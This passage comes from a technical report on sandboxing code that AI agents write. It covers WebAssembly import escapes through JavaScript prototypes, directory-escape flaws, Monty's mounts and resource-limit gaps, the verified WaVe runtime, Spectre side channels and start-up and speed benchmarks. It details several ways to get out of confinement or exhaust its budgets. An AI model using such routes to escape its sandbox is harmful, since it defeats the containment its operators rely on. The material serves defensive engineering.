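JavaScript can widen a module's access even when the developer supplies no imports. The weather module declares its one import as `"host"` and `"get_temp"`. A JavaScript host provides it through an object whose `host` property has a `get_temp` property. As Rinsma (2025) points out in *Popping an alert from a sandboxed WebAssembly module*, the specification requires the engine to find both by JavaScript's ordinary property lookup. If an object lacks a property, the lookup continues in its *prototype*, a parent object from which it inherits, and ordinary objects all inherit a standard set of functions.

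A module can therefore import functions that the host never put in the object, even if the object is empty. One of these creates a JavaScript function from text. WebAssembly has no simple way to make a JavaScript string or call the resulting function, so Rinsma used other inherited functions to do both. A module that should have been able only to compute then ran JavaScript of his choosing.

The engines were following the specification, so this is not a bug in them. Rinsma says he broke a boundary that "may not have been intended, but that many assume exists". The mistake is assuming that a host supplies no imports when it passes an empty object.

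The host can keep a module from importing inherited JavaScript properties by passing import objects that have no prototype, so a lookup finds only the names the host listed. The host has to do this for both the outer and inner objects, because the engine performs a lookup in each. A module's imports are fixed before it runs, so the host can also check them against its own list and refuse a module that imports anything else.

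This problem affects only JavaScript hosts that accept modules from strangers, for example to support plug-ins. If a model writes Python for a copy of CPython that the operator chose, the script cannot add imports to the module. Runtimes such as Wasmtime do not look up imports in JavaScript objects when a host program uses them directly. The flaw that Cohere fixed in Terrarium was of the same kind, though, since it also involved JavaScript's prototype chain.

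### Confining a guest to one directory

Many scripts need files, and a sensible developer grants one directory. The host then has to make sure that each path the guest supplies leads to something inside it, which is harder than it looks. The obvious check compares the start of the path with the name of the directory:

```
allowed directory:     /data
requested path:        /database/users.txt
starts with "/data"?   yes
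```

Comparing whole path components fixes this case, but a path can also contain `..`, which means the directory above. For example, `/data/../keys.txt` leads outside `/data`. A *symbolic link* is a directory entry that redirects to another path, so a name inside `/data` can refer to a file elsewhere. Another program may also change what a path refers to after the host checks it but before the host opens it.

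These mistakes occur in software that agents use. The developers of the Model Context Protocol publish a file server that gives models access to directories the user allows. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025), models could reach files outside those directories because of flaws in how the server's check matched prefixes and handled symbolic links. Version 2025.7.1 fixed this in July 2025.

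Monty relies on *mounts* instead, which Pydantic's *Filesystem Access* explains. A mount connects a directory on the host to an invented path in the sandbox. Suppose the host's `reports` directory appears to the guest as `/data`, and the script reads `/data/london.txt`:

1. The interpreter suspends and gives the host a description of the request.
2. The host finds the mount that covers the path and removes the mount's name, which leaves `london.txt`.
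3. It opens `london.txt` relative to a *descriptor*, a reference to the `reports` directory that the operating system issued when the host set up the mount.
4. The host returns the contents, and the script resumes.

The descriptor rejects any path that leads out of its directory. Pydantic's *monty-fs*, the reference for the component that handles this, describes the boundary as "Enforced by the operating system, not by path arithmetic". The host still tidies the guest's path, but a mistake there should not open another directory. The descriptor also stays attached to the directory the host originally opened, so nobody can redirect the mount by renaming that directory and putting another in its place.

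The guest receives only virtual paths. If a script resolves a path to its full form, the result starts with `/data`, and the error for an attempted escape omits the host path to avoid revealing the host's layout.

Pydantic accepted some inconvenience to make Monty's mounts safer. Monty rejects symbolic links with absolute paths, even those that lead back inside the mounted directory. It also reports an error before the script starts if two mounts in the same run have overlapping host directories. Otherwise, if a developer mounted a directory for reading and writing and one of its subdirectories as read-only, a script could write to the protected files through the parent's path.

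A mount has one of three modes. A read-only mount rejects writes. The default, called overlay, lets the script write and read back its changes, but keeps them in memory and discards them when that piece of code finishes. A read-write mount changes the host's real files. Pydantic warns that Python may import a file the guest wrote, and that other tools automatically run or read certain project files, such as test configuration and scripts triggered by version control. Guest code that stayed inside its directory could therefore have its instructions run outside the sandbox, for example when a programmer runs the tests the next day. Pydantic advises using this mode only for directories that contain no code or configuration.

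A developer can also answer Monty's file requests with their own function, but then none of the mount's protections apply. The weakness Stanislav Fort found in the first Hack Monty round was probably of this kind. It did not let him read either secret. Pydantic places the fix in the harness (the host-side program that decides whether to allow each request) rather than in the interpreter.

The weakness was in the contest's own filesystem, so it is little evidence of how secure Monty's mounts are. It does show that a team that designed its interpreter around confinement could still make a mistake in the code next to it. A file request that reaches faulty host code can cause harm even if Rust's memory checks have no flaws.

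### WASI and a verified runtime

WebAssembly programs outside browsers usually reach files and networks through the WebAssembly System Interface (WASI), a standard set of imports. *WaVe*, by Johnson, Laufer and colleagues, identifies three guarantees that a runtime must give when it implements WASI. Host code that acts for the guest may access only the guest's linear memory. The guest may open only files under its assigned root directory. It may connect only to network addresses on a list that the host wrote and the guest cannot change.

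Even to delete a directory, the runtime has to check that the path's text lies inside linear memory and that the path stays under the root once links are followed, translate the path for the operating system, call the kernel with the right options, and translate any error back. WASI is based on part of POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems, and its specification is written in ordinary English. Developers have to work out many details themselves, and these differ between operating systems.

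Wasmer, one of the runtimes that Johnson and colleagues studied, had a flaw in this very call. In simplified form, it did this:

```
path     = the text the guest supplied
safepath = path, checked and translated
delete the directory at path
```

The check was correct, and Wasmer applied it properly in eight other calls. In this call, the last line used the original path instead of the checked one, so a guest could delete directories outside its root. Cranelift's ARM flaw was similar in that the load used a different address from the one that passed the check.

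Host code can also break the guarantee about memory. Native Client had a function that copied data into memory shared with the guest, and it checked that the offset plus the length did not exceed the size of that memory. Suppose both numbers are 32-bit, the memory has 65,536 bytes, and the guest asks to write 1,000 bytes at offset 4,294,967,000. The sum is too large for 32 bits, so it wraps around to 704. Since 704 is less than 65,536, the check passes, and the host writes almost 4 GiB past the start of the memory. Johnson and colleagues found similar overflows in Wasmer and in WAMR, another WebAssembly runtime. Even a compiler that confines the guest perfectly cannot prevent this, because the host's own code makes the access.

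WaVe is a runtime whose developers prove the absence of such mistakes instead of testing for them. It implements the 45 calls of WASI in Rust, plus proposed calls for networking. A specification of the operating system lists the security-relevant effects of each system call. Reading from a file, for example, accesses an open file and writes a given number of bytes at a given place in memory. A separate 43-line policy defines which effects are safe. Before WaVe runs, a verification tool collects every effect that each WASI call could have for any arguments, and rejects WaVe's code if any of them might violate the policy.

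For memory, the policy requires each access to lie within the guest's linear memory and the sum of address and length not to wrap around. In the example above, 704 is smaller than the offset it came from, so the runtime would have to reject the request, and if its developers had forgotten the check, the code would not compile. For files, the policy requires a relative path that starts from the guest's root, and it counts the path's depth after each component:

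| Path | Depth after each component | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `london/../paris.txt` | 1, 0, 1 | allowed |
| `london/../../keys.txt` | 1, 0, −1, 0 | rejected |
| `../other/notes.txt` | −1, 0, 1 | rejected |

Checking only the final depth is not enough, because the last path ends at depth 1 but in somebody else's directory. Counting depth works only if no component is a symbolic link. WaVe therefore follows the links first, and the tool verifies that the resulting path contains none. A bug in following the links could still make WaVe open the wrong file, but not one outside the root.

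Code with the Wasmer flaw would fail this test. The verifier has established that the translated path satisfies the policy, but not that the guest's original path does, so it would reject a deletion that used the original.

WaVe's guarantee holds only if 1,357 of its 7,264 lines are correct, along with the verification tool and the operating system. Those lines include the policy, a 567-line specification of system calls on Linux and macOS, and hand-written supplements to the tool. Because an error in the specification would undermine the proof, Johnson and colleagues compared the specification with the behaviour of real systems on generated inputs, running each test for 24 hours. They found no errors in it, but they did find one bug in WaVe's clean-up code, which left a directory open and could eventually exhaust the host's file descriptors.

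They also ran the same sequences of calls on WaVe, Wasmtime, Wasmer and WAMR. WaVe agreed with the majority every time, and the others had several faults. Wasmer, for example, let guests write to files they had opened only for reading.

Verification did not make WaVe slow. On a set of database tests with about 811,000 WASI calls, WaVe took 1.11 times as long as the operating system alone to carry out the calls, and Wasmtime took 1.59 times as long. WaVe was slower at opening files, which involves following links. Part of WaVe's overall advantage came from omitting features such as Wasmtime's support for overlapping calls. The comparison also used an early version of Wasmtime (0.31.0), so it does not show that WaVe would beat today's Wasmtime.

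WaVe's guarantee assumes that each guest runs a single thread and that the root directory contains no files with special meanings, such as the one through which Linux exposes a process's own memory. WaVe does not verify the loading of the guest's compiled code. It also checks a path in one step and uses it in another, so another process with access to the same files could swap in a link between the two steps. Monty's mounts address this by leaving the access decision to a single operation on an open directory, though Pydantic has not offered a proof for them. A host that accepts files from several guests at once would need both a proof and protection against such swaps.

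### Fewer calls and fewer secrets

The surest way to limit the host's exposure is to give the sandboxed code fewer external calls. Each call adds host code that has to be correct, and WASI adds 45 of them. A script that converts temperatures needs none of these. CPython in WebAssembly does need files, at least to load its own library, but the host can supply them from memory instead of a real directory.

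The remaining calls should be for specific tasks, such as `get_temp` and `read_report`, so that the host controls which service is contacted and which file is opened. If an agent must work with files it chooses, a developer can still limit its access. Pydantic's *FileSystem*, a set of file tools for agents, confines agents to one root directory, checks every path and its symbolic links before any access, and filters files by patterns that allow, deny or protect them.

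Host functions also have to check their arguments, even narrow ones. A version of `get_temp` that puts its arguments into a web address expects two numbers, but guest code can send it text that changes the rest of the request. A few lines prevent this:

```python
def get_temp(lat, lng):
    if type(lat) not in (int, float) or type(lng) not in (int, float):
        raise TypeError('expected numbers')
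    if not (-90 <= lat <= 90 and -180 <= lng <= 180):
        raise ValueError('not a place on Earth')
    return ask_weather_service(lat, lng)
```

A function sometimes has to reject a well-formed argument. `read_customer(id)` is Pydantic's example of a proper tool, yet a script could call it with every number from one up and collect the whole customer list. The function has to check whether the agent's user may see the requested customer. Guest code must not supply the user's identity, because it could then claim to be anyone.

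Keeping secrets out of the process reduces the harm when a check fails. In Tokarev and Pearl's cases, escaped code could access whatever its process could, so the same flaw was nearly harmless on a laptop with no credentials and very serious on a machine that signed software releases. They advise running such builds in short-lived containers, without network access and with keys that soon expire. *Hack Monty 2* (Colvin, 2026) quotes Prefect, which helped pay for the second Hack Monty round, making the same point about running an interpreter inside the main program: "Embedded also means a sandbox escape is a host compromise."

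Monty's separate workers start without the host's secrets, which protects those secrets from a memory error in the interpreter. It doesn't protect them from `read_file`, because host functions run in the main process, where the secrets are. An operator could run each host function in its own process with only the key it needs, so that the weather tool could expose only the weather key.

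## Running out of resources, and leaking through timing

A guest program can harm the host even if it stays inside its own memory and calls only `get_temp`. Despite bounds checks, it can use up processor time or memory that other programs need, and it can sometimes measure how long operations take and infer data it cannot read directly.

### Counting the guest's work

An endless loop is the simplest way for untrusted code to use up resources. When Dejaeghere and colleagues compiled one as an eBPF program for the Linux kernel, the kernel's verifier rejected it, because the verifier accepts only programs it can show will finish. Wasmtime ran the same loop and hung, because nothing limited its running time. Agents' scripts need ordinary loops, so a sandbox for them usually accepts any program and stops it if it exceeds a set amount of work.

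An interpreter can easily enforce a time limit because every step of the script goes through the interpreter's code. According to *Resource limits*, Pydantic's list of Monty's known limitations, Monty's loop checks the clock at every 256th instruction. Many built-in functions that process a long series of items check it at every 64th item. When time runs out, Monty ends the script with an error that the script cannot catch.

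Compiled code runs directly on the processor, so the compiler has to insert the checks. Wasmtime's *Interrupting Wasm Execution* sets out two methods:

```
fuel      subtract the work just done from a counter
          stop if the counter has run out

epochs    read a number that the host increases from time to time
          stop if the number has reached the guest's deadline
```

If a loop uses 5 units of fuel per pass and the host gives it 10,000, the loop stops after 2,000 passes every time it runs. With epochs, the stopping point depends on how fast the machine is running, so the same program may finish on one run and not on the next. Wasmtime's developers estimate that epochs slow programs by around 10%. They say fuel slows programs more but give no figure. In a discussion that pepyakin opened on Wasmtime's issue tracker, Crichton named fuel's predictability as a main reason for keeping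 both methods. With either method, the host can end the program or pause it and decide later whether to continue.

When CPython runs inside WebAssembly, these checks also cover its parser and built-in functions, because the compiler treats them like any other code in the module. The checks do not cover host functions. The documentation of an Erlang interpreter for WebAssembly, which also uses fuel, warns that fuel "bounds work, not time", since a host function that blocks forever consumes none. The epoch still advances during such a call, but the guest checks it only when it runs again. A host function therefore needs its own timeout.

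Memory is easier to limit in WebAssembly because a module's linear memory can grow only through an explicit request, which Wasmtime lets the host refuse. This limit doesn't cover the runtime's own records or anything that host functions allocate. Objects managed by the runtime, a newer WebAssembly feature, also lie outside linear memory. In the Erlang interpreter, a guest that filled an array of 20 million elements once took 1.8 GB while the usage counted against every limit stayed at zero. Its developers now count these objects too.

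### Gaps in Monty's limits

Monty limits a script's time and memory only if the host sets budgets, and a script can get around those budgets in several documented ways.

Monty starts timing a script when its bytecode starts running, so the time spent parsing and compiling the script doesn't count against its time budget. Monty limits how deeply a script can nest its code, which rules out some of the worst cases of slow compilation. When a script runs code through `eval` or `exec`, the time spent compiling that code does count, because the clock is already running.

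Some built-in operations also run for a long time between time checks. Converting a string to uppercase never checks the clock, but the time it takes grows only in proportion to the string's length, which the memory limit restricts. Comparing nested structures can take much longer if their parts refer to the same objects. The work can double with each level, so 40 levels could take about a trillion steps while using hardly any extra memory.

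The clock stops while a script waits for a host function, so that a slow weather service doesn't use up the script's time limit. If `get_temp` took a minute, a script could call it 1,000 times, the default maximum, and occupy its session for almost 17 hours while using very little of that limit. Sleeping doesn't count either. Each sleep lasts at most ten seconds by default, but 1,000 of them would still take nearly three hours.

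An agent often sends several snippets to one session so that later snippets can use variables from earlier ones. Monty's time budgets restart with each snippet. With a one-second budget, 1,000 snippets could use almost 17 minutes of computing, and no setting in Monty limits the total.

Monty checks memory use against the limit at certain points while the script runs, so one operation could allocate gigabytes between checks. Monty therefore calculates the size of many results in advance, and `'x' * 10**12`, which would create a trillion-character string, fails immediately. It cannot predict the size of every result, so some operations, such as a text search that returns several pieces for each match, can still build up a large amount of data between checks.

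Pydantic's *Resource Limits*, its guide for hosts, gives a way to close each gap from outside the interpreter:

| Gap | Host-side limit | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling comes before the clock starts | `request_timeout`, a deadline after which the host kills the worker process | none for local workers |
| A built-in operation runs too long | the same deadline, or a grace period after the time budget | one second of grace, if the host has set a budget |
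| The clock stops during external calls | `max_suspensions`, a maximum number of calls, plus a timeout in each host function | 1,000 calls per session |
| Sleeping costs nothing | `max_total_sleep_secs` | off |
| Each snippet gets a new time budget | host code that adds up the time each turn reports and ends the session | none |
| One operation allocates too much | a hard ceiling that kills the worker, plus an operating-system limit on the process | a few MiB above the memory limit, if the host has set one |

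`request_timeout` starts again after every external call, so it cannot replace the other limits. Pydantic recommends setting it together with a time budget.

The checks inside the interpreter let an ordinary script fail with a clear error, but Pydantic says "they are not the safety boundary". The guarantee comes from the host's ability to kill the worker. Monty therefore confines memory access through its interpreter and resource use through a separate process. A Rust developer who runs the core package inside the host program loses the protection of the separate process. Unless that developer also installs Monty's memory allocator, Monty reads memory use as zero and never enforces the memory limit.

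### How Spectre reads past a check

A *side channel* leaks information through a program's side effects, such as its running time, rather than its output. CaMeL's loops and errors can reveal secrets this way. The Spectre attacks, which became public in January 2018, use a side channel in the processor.

When a program checks that a position lies inside a list before reading the item there, the processor may not have the list's length yet, so it predicts the result from earlier checks and continues. If the prediction was wrong, it discards the results, but any data it loaded in the meantime stays in the *cache*, a small, fast store for recently used memory. An attacker can make the check pass many times and then supply a position outside the list. The processor may then read a secret before the check fails, and use it to select another piece of data to load. The program never receives the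 secret, but the attacker can infer it by finding which piece of data now loads quickly. Linux kernel documentation's *Spectre Side Channels* notes that these attacks read memory but do not modify it. Most modern high-speed processors are vulnerable.

The kernel documentation calls this *variant 1*. In *variant 2*, the attacker makes the processor mispredict where a jump leads, so that it briefly runs code the program would never run at that point.

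Compiled guest code is well suited to both, because it runs on the processor at full speed and its author largely determines the order of instructions. An ordinary 32-bit linear memory gives some protection, because its loads have no bounds check for the processor to speculate past and every address they compute lies in the reserved range. But in *Swivel*, Disselkoen, Moghimi and colleagues (2021) broke out of the Lucet runtime through the bounds check on a module's function table. They also point out that a mispredicted jump can land in the middle of an instruction, where the compiler's address rules no longer hold. A 64-bit memory needs explicit checks on ordinary loads as well, which gives an attacker more checks to exploit.

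A guest can also make another guest, or the host, leak data by filling the processor's prediction records with misleading entries, because programs on the same processor share these records. Running guests in separate processes stops them from reading each other's memory directly, but Disselkoen and colleagues warn that it doesn't fully stop this attack.

### Masks, fences and their cost

*Index masking* uses arithmetic, rather than relying on a prediction, to keep loads inside a table. For a table of eight entries, numbered 0 to 7, the program keeps only the last three binary digits of the position before each load. Position 13 is 1101 in binary, so it becomes 101, or 5. The ordinary check still rejects position 13, but if the processor runs past that check, it reads entry 5 instead of something outside the table. Wahbe and colleagues confined stores in the same way in 1993, long before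 Spectre was known. Samsung's notes on the Linux kernel show this mask applied to arrays that ordinary users' eBPF programs can reach.

Masks protect only the loads that have them. Linux's developers add them case by case, and according to the kernel documentation, they are not guaranteed to cover every variant 1 attack. A more general defence is a *fence*, an instruction that makes the processor wait until earlier instructions have finished, which loses much of the speed gained from prediction.

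Disselkoen and colleagues built Swivel, a modified WebAssembly compiler, to avoid most fences. It divides the code into straight-line blocks, masks every memory access within them, and controls the jumps between them. They measured it on the programs from a standard benchmark, SPEC 2006, that could run as WebAssembly:

| Defence | Cost |
|---|---|
| Fence before every load | 7.3 to 19.6 times as slow |
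| Fences that stop the processor running ahead | 1.8 to 7.3 times as slow |
| Swivel, software only, randomised | at most 10.3% slower |
| Swivel, software only, deterministic | 3.3% to 86.1% slower, average 47.3% |
| Swivel with processor support, deterministic | 8.0% to 240.2% slower, average 96.3% |

The randomised version places each guest at an unpredictable address and clears some of the processor's predictions when control passes between guest and host. This stops a guest from reading outside its own memory, but only makes the indirect attacks harder. The deterministic versions are meant to eliminate all three kinds of attack if the compiler is correct.

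These measurements date from 2021, and ordinary runtimes have adopted less protection. Dejaeghere and colleagues report that by 2023 Wasmtime protected the function-table check and some other instructions, and its developers planned further defences. *Comparing Security and Efficiency of WebAssembly and Linux Containers in Kubernetes* (2024) found no mention of Spectre defences in the code or documentation of WasmEdge, another runtime. *VeriFence* (2024) reports that all high-performance processors still needed software defences against the attacks of 2018.

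### The interpreter in the Linux kernel

Spectre attacks may be possible against interpreters too, even though the guest never supplies a machine instruction. A handler for `temps[i]` checks the index before it reads an item, but the processor can run ahead and read the item before the check finishes. An attack is probably harder than on compiled code, because each guest step takes many machine instructions, which gives the guest less control over what the processor does after the check. The kernel's developers applied index masking in their eBPF interpreter as well as in compiled eBPF code.

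The first public variant 2 attack used that interpreter to read the host kernel's memory from inside a virtual machine. Google's Project Zero, a team of security researchers, could make the processor mispredict a jump in the kernel, but they needed it to land on code that would read an address of their choice and leave a trace. They wrote that finding suitable fragments "seems annoying", so they used the eBPF interpreter instead. The interpreter only had to be present in the kernel's memory, so the attack worked even though the virtual machine had no legitimate way to start it.

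In *bpf*, a message accompanying a kernel patch, Starovoitov (2018) quotes this account and proposes an option that removes the interpreter, so that the kernel always compiles eBPF programs. In the mailing-list thread *Retpoline* (2018), a developer wrote of the just-in-time compiler, "Ironically JIT is more secure than interpreter". The change was in the main kernel within three weeks, and Kroah-Hartman (2018), in *bpf*, proposed it for the stable 4.14 series.

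This case shows that an interpreter can help an attacker who never gets to use it normally. An interpreter performs whatever operations its input data specify, and eBPF's operations include loading from a memory address. Monty has no such operation, which probably makes its code less useful for this purpose. The case does not show that a Monty script could escape, because the attackers did not escape from an interpreter that was running their program.

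Compiled eBPF can also leak data through speculative execution. Gupta's *Unprivileged BPF default* proposed turning off eBPF for ordinary users by default on processors that Spectre affects. Rapid7's *bpf* describes another problem, which the kernel's developers dealt with in 2026. When the kernel put a newly compiled program where an old one had been, the processor could apply predictions left over from the old program. The kernel can now clear those predictions before it reuses the memory, and Gupta's *Backports available* (2026) announced versions of the fix for older kernels in July. *BeeBox*, by Jin, Gaidis and Kemerlis, uses a method similar to software fault isolation to try to confine eBPF's speculative behaviour as a whole.

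### Taking away the clock

A timing attack needs a way to measure time, so a host can try to keep clocks from untrusted code. Pydantic explains that freezing Monty's clock also stops the timers Python programs use to measure short intervals. A separate function that reports processor time returns zero unless the host enables it.

Cloudflare had gone further with Workers, its service for running customers' scripts, which puts thousands of customers in one process. A script's clock advanced only when the script communicated with the outside. Scripts could not run several threads, because a thread that counts continuously can serve as a clock. Cloudflare also monitored the processor for signs of Spectre attacks and moved suspicious scripts into separate processes.

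*Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (2026), by Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues, several of whom work for Cloudflare, showed on Cloudflare's live system that these measures were not enough. Their script got the time from another machine over the network, and repeated the measured effect until it was large enough for that imprecise clock to detect. It read an access token from a second script, which the team had set up as the victim, at up to 12 bits per second with 99.16% accuracy. An earlier attack read 120 bits per hour, so a 256-bit key would have taken it more than two hours, compared with about 21 seconds for the new attack at its top speed. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had used the weakness against customers.

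A frozen clock therefore protects against timing attacks only to the extent that the script's external calls don't reveal the time. A Monty script with no external calls has no outside clock to consult. But if the host provides `get_temp`, the weather service's reply might include the time. Someone outside could also time how long the agent takes to answer, though the kernel documentation describes Spectre attacks over a network as difficult and slow.

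Cloudflare's fixes do not depend on hiding the time. The company adopted the V8 sandbox, which replaces many full addresses with offsets and table entries, so the processor has fewer to follow when it runs instructions ahead of time. It also improved its detection and assigned each customer's memory a protection key, a processor feature that blocks access from code without the matching key. Disselkoen and colleagues note that Intel's version supports only 16 protected regions, so with thousands of customers in one process, some probably have to share a key.

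## What each method costs, and how the two are combined

A sandbox takes time to start and slows the script while it runs. It also limits the language, so a script that uses a missing feature fails. The sandbox that starts fastest may run code slowest, so the best choice depends on the job.

### Start-up time

Pydantic's *Comparison to Alternatives* has the fullest published timings. Pydantic sells support for one of the products and ran most of the tests on one Apple computer in September 2026.

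| Sandbox | New sandbox | Ten commands | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monty, workers already started | 0.8 ms | 0.4 ms | 1.2 ms |
| Monty, no workers yet | 5 ms | 0.4 ms | 5 ms |
| CPython in WebAssembly (WASI), run by Wasmtime | 16 ms | 180 ms | 200 ms |
| Docker container | 195 ms | 700 ms | 900 ms |
| Daytona, a remote sandbox service | 1,500 ms | 400 ms | 1,900 ms |
| Pyodide in Deno | 2,700 ms | 35 ms | 2,700 ms |

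"New sandbox" is the time from requesting a clean sandbox to receiving the result of `1 + 1`. "Ten commands" is the time to run ten snippets in an existing sandbox, as an agent might during a task. The last column is the rounded sum of the two.

The first row favors Monty because the application had already started its workers. The 0.8 ms covers only reserving one, while the other products start from nothing. The second row is the fairer comparison because Monty also has to start a worker, and it is still about three times as fast as WebAssembly.

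The ten commands also favour Monty, because its session keeps variables from one command to the next. In Pydantic's tests, the other sandboxes lost all variables after each command, so the tenth command had to repeat the first nine. The WebAssembly row includes ten starts of CPython, which at 16 ms each would account for most of the 180 ms. A WebAssembly build that kept its interpreter running would avoid the repeated starts.

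Loading the compiled WebAssembly module takes about 1.5 ms of the 16 ms, and CPython's own start-up takes most of the rest. The 16 ms figure assumes that the operator has compiled the module in advance. Otherwise a new sandbox takes about 95 ms if Wasmtime has a cached copy and about 340 ms if it has to compile from scratch. Ordinary CPython in a new process with no sandbox takes about 30 ms on Pydantic's machine. *EffGen* (2026), which describes a framework for agents that use small models, reports a similar median of 28.1 ms on Linux for a one-line Python script in a lightly isolated process.

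The time to create a sandbox on the remote service is less certain. Daytona advertises under 90 ms, but Pydantic could not reproduce this with the default settings in Daytona's European region. When Pydantic repeated the test from data centres, it took 0.5 to 1.1 seconds.

These differences matter less to users than they seem to. *From Translation to Superset* (2026), about a production agent that its developers translated from Rust to Python, gives a figure of 1 to 10 seconds for one round trip to the model. A user waiting that long won't notice whether the sandbox took 1 ms or 16 ms, but might notice Docker's 0.9 seconds or Pyodide's 2.7. An operator who runs thousands of scripts a minute has more reason to care, because starting a sandbox also uses processor time.

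### Language coverage

Docker and the remote services run all of Python with any library. Pyodide supports almost all libraries. CPython compiled for WASI runs nearly the whole language, as well as packages written purely in Python. Packages with C code need a special build, and network sockets, threads and starting other programs don't work. Monty supports the least. It has a limited standard library and no third-party packages, and its classes cannot extend built-in types such as `list`.

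In *pydantic-monty investigation*, Willison (2026) had a coding agent review Monty in May. The agent reported that unsupported features generally cause a clear error inside the sandbox. But rewriting the script requires another model call, which takes far longer than starting Monty or CPython in WebAssembly.

Over a run of ten commands, Monty saves about 0.2 seconds compared with CPython in WebAssembly. If a call to the model takes 5 seconds, Monty loses that advantage once more than 1 run in 25 needs an extra call because of a missing feature. A model that knows Monty's subset of Python well may stay below that rate, but one that often tries to use pandas will not.

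### Running speed

Nobody outside Pydantic appears to have published independent timings of Monty. The nearest substitute is CodSpeed, a service that runs software projects' benchmarks, where Pydantic has timed its own test programs in both Monty and CPython:

| Test program | Monty | CPython | Monty's time relative to CPython |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fibonacci numbers | 156 ms | 54.9 ms | 2.8 |
| mixed features (`kitchen_sink`) | 63.1 µs | 24.4 µs | 2.6 |
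| function call with named arguments | 19.7 µs | 9.7 µs | 2.0 |
| adding strings to a list | 110.4 ms | 77.7 ms | 1.4 |
| simple loop | 269.7 µs | 215 µs | 1.3 |
| `end_to_end` | 39.1 µs | 206.2 µs | 0.2 |

Monty is slower than CPython in every row but the last, where it is five times as fast. That test probably includes parsing and compiling a short script, which would explain the difference. The CPython runs are about a month older than the Monty runs. Monty had not become faster in a later set of CodSpeed results, where it took 171.6 ms for the Fibonacci program.

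For WebAssembly, researchers and developers have measured the gap between interpreting and compiling the same module:

- A commenter on Hacker News reported that Wasmi, a WebAssembly interpreter, ran 2.5 to 5.2 times slower than simple compilers and 5.3 to 10.7 times slower than optimising ones, depending on the hardware.
- In an informal test that a user posted to a Bytecode Alliance (2025) chat, a program compiled by Cranelift ran about 20 times as fast as in two interpreters. Another participant pointed out that the wrong build settings can affect Wasmi's speed by up to 50%. Wasmi also used about a fifth as much memory as Cranelift.
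- *WebAssembly on Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (2025) reports that on one small chip, the interpreter Wasm3 took 11 times as long as native code to sort 100 numbers.

Compiled WebAssembly comes much closer to native speed. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026) found that WAMR was about 24% slower than native code on PolyBench, a set of numerical programs. *Performance of WebAssembly runtimes in 2026* (2026) reports larger gaps on the cryptography library libsodium, where Wasmtime took 2.41 times as long as native code, WAMR 1.57 times and Node.js 7.95 times. New WebAssembly instructions for arithmetic on very large numbers cut Wasmtime's time to 1.46 times native. Libsodium uses such arithmetic heavily, so other programs would probably gain less.

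The same test showed how easily an operator can run code in the wrong mode by accident. A new version of WasmEdge interpreted modules that its compiler had already translated, and it appeared extremely slow until the tester set an option to run the compiled code.

The tool wasm2c translates a module into C, which an ordinary C compiler turns into machine code. *The best WebAssembly runtime may still be no runtime at all* (2026) found that libsodium programs compiled this way took 0.81 times as long as under Wasmtime. The method resembles rWasm's, but C has no equivalent of Rust's memory checks, so confinement depends on wasm2c and the C compiler being correct.

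None of these figures directly measures CPython inside WebAssembly, which can slow an interpreter more than a numerical program. wingolog's *the value of a performance oracle* (2026) reports that making each of an interpreter's handlers jump straight to the next, instead of using an ordinary loop, made the interpreter 1.5 times as fast in native code but slower under Wasmtime.

### The break-even point

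Start-up time and running speed combine in a simple formula:

```
total time = start-up + slowdown × native running time
```

The slowdown is how many times longer the code takes in the sandbox than outside it. For a Python script, the native running time is what ordinary CPython needs. Two methods tie when their totals are equal, which happens at:

```
native running time = (difference in start-up) / (difference in slowdown)
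```

When one method starts faster and the other runs faster, the first finishes sooner only on jobs too short for the second to make up for its slower start. If one method both starts and runs faster, it finishes sooner on jobs of any length.

This comparison uses a ten-line tool script and a computation that takes CPython one minute. A reasonable guess for the script's time in CPython, excluding the time its tools take, is about 0.025 ms, which is how long CPython needs for the `kitchen_sink` test. Monty's slowdown of 2.8 comes from the Fibonacci test, while the slowdowns of 1.5 for CPython in WebAssembly and 1.0 for a container are assumptions.

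| Method | Start-up | Slowdown | Ten-line script | Long computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monty, workers started | 0.8 ms | 2.8 | 0.87 ms | 168 s |
| CPython in WebAssembly | 16 ms | 1.5 | 16 ms | 90 s |
| CPython in a container | 195 ms | 1.0 | 195 ms | 60 s |

Start-up time matters most for short programs, and running speed matters most for long ones. Two methods take the same total time when the program's CPython running time equals the difference in their start-up times divided by the difference in their slowdowns relative to CPython. For Monty and WebAssembly, this is 15.2 / 1.3, or about 12 ms. For WebAssembly and the container, it is 179 / 0.5, or 358 ms.

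These break-even points depend heavily on the assumptions. If WebAssembly slowed CPython by a factor of 2.41, as Wasmtime slowed libsodium, it would tie with Monty at 39 ms and with the container at 127 ms. On the simple loop, Monty's slowdown is only a factor of 1.3, so Monty would beat WebAssembly at every length. For heavy work, the gap between Monty and a container is often wider than the table shows, because a container can load numpy, which does its arithmetic in compiled code, and Monty cannot.

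When the model has just written the program, compile time counts as part of start-up time. By the same formula, the slow LLVM compiler in Chadha and colleagues' Wasmer tests takes less total time than the simplest compiler only if its code runs for more than about 0.9 seconds.

### Interpreters inside WebAssembly

An interpreter compiled to WebAssembly gives untrusted code a small language to run in and confines the interpreter's own memory bugs. Willison (2026), in *Running Python code in a sandbox with MicroPython and WASM*, built such a sandbox as a 362 KB module from MicroPython, a small version of Python for microcontrollers.

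MicroPython normally starts, runs one program and stops. To keep variables between snippets, Willison runs a program inside the interpreter that calls a host function, which waits for the next snippet. The program runs the snippet, reports that it has finished and calls the function again, so the interpreter doesn't have to restart.

A coding agent wrote the 78 lines of C that connect MicroPython to the host functions. Willison, who does not consider himself a C programmer, accepts this because the C runs inside WebAssembly, where he expects a fatal flaw to cause only an exception. That is a fair argument about memory errors if Wasmtime has no bug the flaw could trigger. He released the package as an early test version and doesn't recommend it to anyone unwilling to take a significant risk. He also challenged a model to break out of the sandbox. It had not succeeded, but a failed attempt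 by one model is weak evidence that the sandbox is secure.

Lovell describes a similar design for JavaScript, in which LangChain compiles QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine written in C, to WebAssembly. To pause a script while a person approves an action, the host saves the engine's linear memory, and later restores it and supplies the answer. Some of a running WebAssembly program's state lies outside linear memory, so this probably works only because no engine function is partway through running while the script waits. Pydantic says its own WebAssembly test case, CPython under Wasmtime, cannot be paused this way.

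Monty can also run inside WebAssembly, as Willison's browser demonstrations showed, and Pydantic's own browser package now runs it this way. The extra boundary adds WebAssembly's slowdown to Monty's own.

### Worker processes and remote workers

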